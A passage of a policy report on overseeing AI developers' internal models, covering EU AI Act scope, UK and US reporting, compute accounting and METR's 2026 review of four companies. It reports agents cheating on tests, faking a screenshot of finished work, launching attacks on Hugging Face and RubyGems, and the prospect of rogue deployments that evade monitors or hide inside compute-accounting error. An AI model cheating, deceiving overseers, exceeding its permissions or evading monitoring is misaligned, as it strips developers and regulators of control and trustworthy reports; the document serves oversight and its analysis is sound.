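Whether the EU AI Act's duties for models apply to a model used only inside the company depends partly on where the engineers using it work. If some of them work in Dublin, the company has put a system into service for its own use in the Union, and recital 97 would treat the model inside that system as placed on the market. That argument is much weaker if they all work in California. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union, which might include code running on European computers, but it applies to systems and so does not by itself trigger the duties for models.

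When the company sells the software, the disputed question is whether the model is "essential" for providing it. The company could argue that its engineers could have written the code by hand and that customers' copies run without the model. The Commission could reply that the company did make the product with the model and may need it for every update. A sensible test would be whether the company could keep supplying and maintaining the software without the model. By that test, the model might not be essential if it wrote only the first version, but it probably would be if it fixes faults every day.

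If the Act covers the model, the developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Because the model exceeds the threshold, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. If the Act does not cover the model, the developer has none of these duties, and the Commission may never learn that the model exists.

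The case for coverage would be weaker still if the model only helped to train a successor. Even if the successor became a product, the original would be one step further from any customer. This is troubling because automated AI research is the internal use that worries safety researchers most, and recital 110 mentions the risk of models training other models.

### What the Commission can do

According to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, commission independent evaluations, require developers to reduce risks and impose fines. The Commission can also require access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to check the summaries it receives.

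The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act's duties for models, refusing to provide access or documents, or giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers. It could therefore fine a developer for leaving a model out of a list it had asked for. But it has to ask for the whole list, because it must specify the information it wants in each request.

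Some of these powers suit products better than internal models. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but this would achieve little if the model has no customers. Its power to make developers reduce risks is more promising, because the required measures could include limits on what an internal model may do. The Commission can use this power only after an evaluation has raised serious, substantiated concerns.

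The AI Office first used its powers within weeks. On 24 August it reportedly sent formal requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Wright. It asked how they test models for cybersecurity risks, how they stop models from taking unsanctioned actions, and how they respond when a model escapes containment. These questions are mainly about controls and do not require the companies to disclose every internal model and its uses. The Act's confidentiality rules may also keep the companies' answers from the public.

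### What the Code of Practice asks

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission approved in 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed. The Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code.

The Code deals with internal deployment more directly than the Act does. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also write a Model Report for the AI Office, which must describe how the company uses the model, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation" of other models. The report must list the versions on the market or in use and explain how their risks and safeguards differ.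 It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI in that work.

A complete and accurate report would reveal a great deal about a model's uses and controls, and could even reveal an internal version of a public model that lacked the usual safeguards. But a company must write a report only once it places a model on the market, so a developer that considers its internal model exempt would not write one.

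### How OpenAI came to report the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the law would have required this if the attack had involved only its internal model, IM1. OpenAI said it did not intend to release IM1. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July 2026, while the incident was under way. The Institute argues that Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the Act's scope, and that OpenAI then had to include IM1 because a report without it would have omitted the main attacker.

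It was also unclear whether the attack counted as a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property, and the agents damaged nothing physical. The Commission's guidelines and the Code extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document is binding. The Institute considers the broader definition sound because regulators are supposed to learn about emerging risks from incident reports.

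In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. The Institute suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why, but this is speculation. The Institute recommends extending the reporting duty to purely internal models whose actions have a substantial impact in the EU, and clarifying whether developers must report near-misses. It also suggests shielding companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do.

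### Three gaps in the European rules

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in AI laws that apply to the European rules to different degrees. The first is unclear scope, about which they are fairly optimistic. They conclude that recital 97 would cover most internal models that do operational work, but the exception for internal processes makes this doubtful. The rules would probably cover a coding assistant that a product depends on, but might not cover a research assistant.

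They also worry that periodic assessments cannot keep up with models that developers change continuously. The Code partly solves this by requiring an updated Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools or more computing power. But the developer decides what is material. If ten successive updates each raised a model's score on some test by 3%, the total increase would be about 34%, although each update looked minor. The Code addresses this by also requiring a developer to act when it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined its earlier safety case. The AI Office could insist that developers compare each version with the one they last reported, rather than with the version immediately before it.

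The third weakness is that regulators know too little to use their powers. Kwon and Casper argue that European officials would receive only a general description of a developer's procedures for internal models, because detailed reports are due only for models on the market. This conflicts somewhat with their view of scope, because if recital 97 treats a working internal model as marketed, its developer also owes a detailed report. How much officials learn about internal models therefore depends on the scope question.

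The duty to notify the Commission is the closest thing in the Act to an inventory, and it is better than anything in SB 53 because it applies to individual models. But a developer doesn't have to declare models it considers exempt, and the Commission could challenge an exemption only if it already knew about the model, perhaps from an informant or a public incident. The Commission could reduce this problem by asking every large developer to list all models trained above the threshold and give a reason for each claimed exemption. A developer might dispute the Commission's authority to ask about models outside the Act, but the dispute would at least reveal where the developer thinks the Act stops applying.

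### Voluntary access in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, tests frontier models but has no legal right to see them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes that existing British laws apply mainly once somebody deploys an AI system, and that regulators cannot test systems or block them before release.

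Developers sometimes give AISI deep access anyway. According to Wright, AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 with the filters that detect and block hacking switched off. A regulator with legal powers might have struggled to get more useful access to that model. But the developer decides which models AISI sees, so AISI cannot use this access to compile an inventory of the developer's models.

Parliament's most detailed proposals are in *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The cross-party committee found ten gaps in British AI safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models and weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment. It praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

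A House of Commons select committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or ban deployment. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and material changes to a system would trigger a new assessment. Companies would also have to report incidents and near-misses.

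These safeguards would apply during development as well as after release, so a British regulator could avoid the EU's argument over when a model reaches the market. The regulator would still need to know that a system existed before designating it as high-risk, so the recommendations would work better if developers also had to register their internal models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies outside the UK's jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. A British order to pause training could bind Google DeepMind's London offices, but a developer that trains and uses its models only in California would have much less reason to obey.

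Prime Minister Andy Burnham addressed AI safety before another parliamentary committee on 30 November, but this was not a formal reply to the report. He said that AI capable of building better models without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He proposed international guardrails under which developers would disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. For now, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Access therefore remains voluntary. Governments normally answer select committee reports within two months, so a formal reply would be due in mid-January 2027.

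## Compute accounting, from the 2023 US reporting order to outside estimates

AI models need chips and electricity to run, and both leave traces outside the company, such as rental contracts, power permits and very large buildings. Compute accounting uses these traces to check whether a developer has declared all its work. An outsider independently estimates how much computing the developer could have done in some period, subtracts the work it has declared, and asks about the rest. The US government has tried once to make companies supply the figures.

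### The reports Washington asked for

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, directing the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. These companies had to describe current and planned training, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

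The order (Federal Register, 2023) set the reporting threshold for models at 10^26 operations, the figure California later adopted, and at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A cluster had to be reported if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their peak 8-bit speed.

In January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS thought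 between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time.

The proposal dealt with failures to report better than SB 53 does. After reporting once, a company would have to confirm by email for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to declare, so BIS could easily notice a missing confirmation and would have a record of any false one. BIS could also draw on the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to inspect premises and records and take sworn testimony.

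### What the reports would have missed

Training triggered the duty to report, whether or not the company meant to release the model. BIS could therefore have learned about a large internal model up to six months before training began. For models trained with more than 10^26 operations, these reports would have given BIS a better inventory than California or the EU has now.

The proposal was much weaker on how companies used their models. If a company finished training a model in March and gave it write access to its codebase in June, the second step would not have triggered a report. BIS could have asked about it in follow-up questions, since the order also covered other information about safety and national security, but it would have had to think to ask. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wanted each quarterly report to include an overview of the company's safety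 practices and past activities, and wanted companies to disclose unforeseen behaviour within a week. Like SB 53, the proposal would not have covered smaller models.

Commerce had not finalised the rule by November 2024, according to the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policies. President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025, and the quarterly reports never began.

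No compulsory federal system has replaced them. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model alarmed officials with its ability to find and exploit security flaws. The order sets up voluntary disclosure of "covered frontier models" before public release (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026), but expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance (NHPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). A model that its developer never plans to release seems to fall outside the arrangement. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report how much computing capacity they have, and each EU notice covers only a single model.

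### How outsiders estimate a developer's compute

Without official reports, the most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match a fleet's peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, covering research, training and inference together:

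| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's chip count in two ways. The first starts from OpenAI's disclosure that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Epoch converts gigawatts into chips using the power draw of each type of server, and assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a short delay for installation. The second method divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the rental price of chips. The two medians for the end of 2025 are close, at 1.74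 million and 1.64 million. For the end of 2024 they were 384,000 and 506,000, a gap of about a third.

These figures depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI reported its own capacity in gigawatts, and a company that wanted to hide capacity could understate that number. For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or added much of its capacity late in the year, or OpenAI's estimate could be wrong.

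Developers have much less control over the evidence in satellite images. AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centres need cooling equipment outside the building, where analysts can count the units and measure the fans. They estimate the power of the computing equipment by multiplying the number of cooling units by each unit's capacity and dividing by an allowance for other sources of heat. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Analysts can also use the backup generators listed in air-quality permits, because companies often size them to match a site's peak demand.

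Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some can still be badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook one kind of cooler for another and got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts. Its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Even when Epoch measures a building accurately, it often can't tell who is using the chips inside, because rental deals tend to be secret.

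Chip sales give a global total to compare with the sites. Epoch estimates from company accounts and analysts' reports that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Customs records can reveal chips that outside observers have lost track of. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a discrepancy that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes as consistent with smuggling.

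### What cloud companies could report

Cloud companies could provide much better figures than satellites. They own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A regulator could therefore cover most of that capacity with reports from these five companies.

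A cloud company knows who rents its chips, how many they rent, for how long and at what price, and it can meter the electricity. If Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave each reported what OpenAI had rented from them, the regulator could calculate the total without relying on OpenAI's own figures. But a cloud company would not normally know which model a customer was running or what the model was doing.

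Executive Order 14110 included a narrow version of this idea. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers and identify those customers, and to extend the rules to foreign resellers. BIS published such a proposal in 2024 (Dorsey & Whitney, 2024). But the legal basis was a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, so Microsoft would not have had to report OpenAI's training runs. Covering American customers would probably require a different law.

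Cloud reports would help less with Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, whose parent companies own the chips. The reports would also need a rule for counting shared business, such as Microsoft running OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch thinks this could take up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet. If the two companies counted it differently, their totals would disagree even if neither had hidden anything.

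### A ledger for one cluster

Suppose a regulator has good figures for a single cluster. The computing it performs is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the share of that speed they achieve on average, times the number of seconds. For 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, running at 40% of peak for 90 days:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

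The developer has declared one training run of 10^26 FLOP, which leaves 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP unexplained. That is enough to train a second model with twice the compute of the declared one. The developer could also have used it for thousands of small experiments, several abandoned training runs, a public chatbot, or coding agents working for its staff.

Compute accounting normally leaves a large share of a developer's computing unexplained, so a regulator who treated that share as suspicious would suspect every developer. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, and Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

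The ledger limits what the developer could have hidden. No undeclared training run on this cluster can have used more than 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If billing records show that customers used 1.5 × 10^26, the limit falls to 0.6 × 10^26, and the regulator can rule out a second run above California's threshold. The figures don't need to be very precise, because a hidden run of 10^26 would use about a third of the cluster's output, which should be detectable from meter readings and rental records.

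Public estimates are too rough for this. An error of a factor of 1.4 would put the cluster's output anywhere from 2.2 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a whole company's output is even harder to estimate. At the same 40% utilization, OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days. The top and bottom of Epoch's interval differ by enough compute for nearly 60 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. These estimates can show that a company lacks the chips for some enormous training run, but not that it has declared every large one.

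### Thousands of agents inside a 0.3% error

Internal inference is much harder to find. Suppose the regulator measures the cluster's compute to within 10^24 FLOP, or about 0.3% of the total. A language model uses roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an error of 10^24 FLOP could cover the production of 5 trillion tokens.

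An agent that writes 50 tokens a second without stopping produces about 390 million tokens in 90 days. The 0.3% error could therefore cover roughly 13,000 such agents over that period. In a fleet the size of OpenAI's, the same percentage would cover about 440,000 agents.

These figures are simplified. Agents spend much of their time reading files and waiting for tools, and reading also takes compute. If an agent read nine tokens for each one it wrote, the total would fall from 13,000 agents to about 1,300. The rule of thumb also underestimates the compute needed per token for long documents, while a smaller model would allow more agents.

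The estimate depends most on the 40% figure. Chips usually run at a much lower share of their peak speed when generating text than when training, because they spend time waiting for data from memory. At 40%, the hidden agents would occupy about 320 of the 100,000 chips. At 4%, they would need about 3,200, and a regulator who counted chip time rather than operations would be more likely to notice them. But even 1,300 agents could do a great deal of research or damage, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number.

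Compute accounts can therefore bound large training runs but reveal little about internal inference. They reveal nothing about controls, since a model needs about the same compute whether or not anyone is monitoring it. Internal inference is also becoming harder to track. Epoch found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. It also estimated that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same error in a compute account could therefore hide nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

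### Finer categories, workload signatures and audited logs

The simplest improvement would be to make developers divide the total into training, experiments, service to customers and internal inference, and name the models behind each figure. A regulator could check the customer category against sales records. It could also question a developer that reported no internal inference while claiming that its models wrote most of its code. But the developer would choose the labels, and the categories overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model generates huge numbers of attempts at a task and learns from the good ones, so much of the "training" is inference. A company could also describe agents doing useful work as part of an experiment, sometimes accurately.

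Physical measurements could test some of these labels. Training a large model usually involves thousands of connected chips constantly exchanging data, whereas a model answering questions can run on a small group of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching power sensors or network taps to AI chips and comparing the readings with declared work. This would protect a company's secrets better than handing over its code, which makes the method attractive for checks between rival governments.

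Much of this technology does not exist yet. One problem Baker and colleagues list is estimating how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should draw. Without such an estimate, a developer could claim that its declared training run achieved 30% of peak speed when it achieved 40%. The run would have finished in three-quarters of the claimed time, leaving time for 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared work. Their proposals also target activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so they would not cover work on only 320 chips. A signature that separates training from inference would not show whether the user was a customer or an employee.

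Audited logs look more promising for checking internal use, especially alongside cloud reports. The cluster provides 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the cloud company confirms that total and the developer's log accounts for all of it, an auditor can pick chip-hours at random and ask what each one was used for. The hidden agents use 320 chips, so a sample of 100 chip-hours has a 28% chance of including at least one of theirs, and a sample of 1,000 has a 96% chance.

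The auditor still has to find out what each sampled chip was doing. A developer could log the hidden agents as an ordinary experiment, so the auditor would need to inspect the stored weights, rerun part of the job, or get a signed record from the chip. Shared servers are harder to audit, because one copy of a model can answer a customer and an employee's agent at almost the same moment. The log entry for that chip would be accurate, but the auditor would need the developer's records of individual requests and permissions to learn what the agent did and which systems it could reach.

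## METR's 2026 review of internal models at four companies

Records of individual requests and permissions stay inside the company, so an outsider needs either legal powers or the developer's consent to learn from them. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI consented to a broader review, in which they let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used and monitored AI. METR had tried part of the method on two models from one company the previous autumn.

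### The 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, several of them inside Anthropic, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or undermining safety research. Anthropic based its case on claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

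METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains how METR checked this case over about ten weeks. A small team read the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic used to conclude that Opus 4 fell below one of the company's danger thresholds.

METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a questionnaire similar to one it had already used with OpenAI. In it, METR listed the assumptions its conclusions would depend on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough for it to match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. Anthropic also had to say whether it was withholding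 anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

That last item tests completeness, since a developer that had left something out would have to lie about it. METR tried to make a false answer riskier by asking Anthropic to let its employees read the answers and seeking interviews with employees who had not yet seen them.

The questionnaire led Anthropic to correct one mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to write reasoning that looks innocent. When METR asked for details, it had to rely on Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

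The interviews were a much weaker check. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR was free to approach other employees, but METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published. That person's account showed no substantial inconsistency with the company's answers. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew that an answer was false and would admit it, interviewing one at random would have a 10% chance of exposing the falsehood, and interviewing ten would have a 65% chance.

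METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the "effective compute" used for each model, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. These estimates helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability from one model to the next.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue misaligned goals "instinctually", without writing anything incriminating in its chain of thought. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication and changed nothing. METR published its questionnaire and its opinion of the answers, but was not able to publish the answers themselves.

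### How the four-company pilot worked

A review of this kind starts from the developer's own argument about models the developer has picked. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a more ambitious plan, under which METR would periodically assess each company as a whole and combine the results into public reports on the industry. It published the first of these, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in May 2026. The pilot had four steps:

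1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR prepared a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as notice and not for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

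The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, so its findings were about two months old when readers saw them. METR assessed companies rather than individual models because a model's opportunity to do harm depends on the permissions and monitoring around it, so the same model could be fairly safe at one company and dangerous at another. A regular schedule meant that a company could not avoid assessment by never releasing a model.

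### What the public learned about inventory, use and controls

The public learned very little about which models the companies were running. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026) notes that METR did not reveal whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview was among the models it tested. The pilot also wasn't designed to produce an inventory. METR asked for the most capable models, so a company could take part fully without mentioning its smaller ones, such as those it used as monitors. METR's later report on Anthropic alone gave more detail. Besides the three recent models described earlier, it listed one from 2022 that Anthropic had never released, according to The Indian Express.

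The companies described their use of AI in broad terms. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, Google reported that AI assisted almost all work that involved writing code, Anthropic reported that AI wrote a large percentage of its code, and OpenAI reported that AI assistance had become part of daily research and development. "A large percentage" could mean 40% or 90%, and a more precise answer was probably available, since Anthropic published a figure only weeks later.

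METR found that AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, often had permissions comparable to those of human employees. Secure AI Now reports that METR knew of no company that strictly required humans to oversee what agents did.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and someone could deliberately disable or fool them. METR learned this partly from a three-week exercise in which one of its researchers tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours adds that two of the four companies required a second person's approval before anyone could access model weights. A third planned to introduce this rule, and he knew of no equivalent at the fourth.

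METR also collected 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived people, or both. One agent faked a screenshot of a working web application as proof that it had finished its task. According to Secure AI Now, 16% of apparently successful runs on METR's hardest tests involved cheating. The rate depended heavily on difficulty. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough.

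The 44 incidents do not show how often agents misbehave at work. METR drew them from public documents, companies' private reports and its own tests, so the number depends on what the companies noticed and chose to share. A company with good monitoring and candid staff would contribute more incidents than a careless one.

### Could agents operate without permission?

METR assessed whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Overall, it concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one highly robust.

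The evidence on means was uneven. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at tasks that needed strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of how an opponent would react, according to METR. 80,000 Hours describes a trial in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four attempts.

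A model might plausibly start a rogue deployment just to finish a task. Developers train agents to complete tasks within a budget of computing power, and an agent that runs short could take more. 80,000 Hours describes this as the main reason a model might do so in mid-2026. Elsewhere it describes models pursuing "their own independent goals", which goes further than METR did. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

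METR found that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Both findings depend on the company already being suspicious, so they are less reassuring if nobody is looking for a rogue deployment.

### What METR tested and what it took on trust

METR's conclusions combined its own experiments with information that only the companies could supply:

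| Subject | METR's own evidence | What the companies supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to assess | Access to the models shared | The choice of models |
| What agents could do | Results on benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks | Accounts of how staff used agents |
| Whether agents would misbehave | Cheating in METR's tests | Incidents reported in private, and details of training |
| Whether safeguards would work | Tests of models with and without written reasoning, and the exercise inside Anthropic | Descriptions of monitoring, model design and training |

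The evidence on abilities is the strongest because METR could give a model a task and observe what it did. The tasks ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. METR could test for cheating in the same way. A company could have interfered with these results only by sharing a weaker model or by training the model to underperform.

METR's view of monitoring relied much more on trust. It thought monitors that read a model's reasoning would probably work, because the most advanced models needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks. METR tested this on four benchmarks, but it also relied on information about how the models were built and on statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. In 2025, Anthropic had given an inaccurate answer about training that affects the chain of thought, apparently in good faith.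 A similar mistake was more likely in this review because four companies were answering and each trained many models.

METR also counted "noteworthy absences of evidence" in its assessment. If agents were often seizing computing power for long-term goals, somebody would probably have noticed by now. This argument is fair, but it assumes that the companies' monitoring can catch such cases and that the companies report them to METR.

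The assessment also depended on each company sharing its most capable model. The report's executive summary states that all four did, but describes no independent check. If a company had shared only its second-best model, METR's test results would have been accurate, but its conclusion about the company could have been too optimistic. One partial remedy, as in the 2025 questionnaire, is to make the company confirm in writing that it has seen no better performance internally. Interviews could test that answer, as could searching the company's computing logs for large jobs that used another model.

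An honest company could also share its best model in February and have a better one by mid-March. A fixed window helps because everybody knows which dates the company's statement covers. METR could ask at the end of the window whether anything had changed.

### Silent exits, redactions and working relationships

METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, for example after seeing a private report it disliked. Even if no company used this option, it gave all four some leverage over METR.

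The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. It admits that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the report. Readers who might have given those details more weight than METR did cannot know that they existed.

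METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. Partly for this reason, it offered the silent exit and was slow to contest redactions. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. Leaving out claims it couldn't defend is good practice, but readers would want to know whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard.

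METR depends on companies mostly for access, and money is less of a problem. It takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to models and the computing needed to run them, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains.

### Why the pilot was still worth having

The pilot gave METR more independence than its earlier arrangements had. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, whereas Anthropic had reviewed METR's text before publication in 2025. Later reviews did not always meet the pilot's standard. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another Anthropic document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from that document, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

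METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, states that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Those terms would have fixed the pilot's problem of unmarked redactions. Although METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill, it also used the review to disagree with the company publicly. It accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

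Ajeya Cotra, who led the pilot with Hjalmar Wijk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because most of these claims are too vague to confirm or refute. In Cotra's view, outside investigators should first produce evidence about the risks and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

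Cotra's argument is persuasive for the risk of losing control of AI, which nobody yet knows how to measure well. It applies less to an inventory of models, because a company can state precisely which models it is running and which systems they can reach, and an auditor can check this. The pilot's unmarked redactions were also a weakness by Cotra's own standard, because outside scientists could not see some of the material METR had used.

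In early 2026, no American regulator had the power to run a compulsory inspection, and the EU's AI Office did not gain its enforcement powers until August. Without the pilot, the public would have had only what each company chose to publish about its own agents. The pilot provided one organisation's view of four competitors over the same four weeks, including the unwelcome finding that agents often had an employee's permissions without strict human oversight.

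Secure AI Now wants Congress to make such assessments compulsory, which would stop companies from withdrawing silently and could bring in those that did not volunteer. But a law would not supply the evaluators. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Company staff, who put substantial effort into working out the process with METR during the pilot, might also be less candid under a compulsory scheme.

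### The repeat planned for late 2026

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026, but no second report on the four companies had appeared as of 20 November. Its website listed two risk assessment exercises, the pilot and one covering August to October. The later one was the investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a narrower question than the pilot's.

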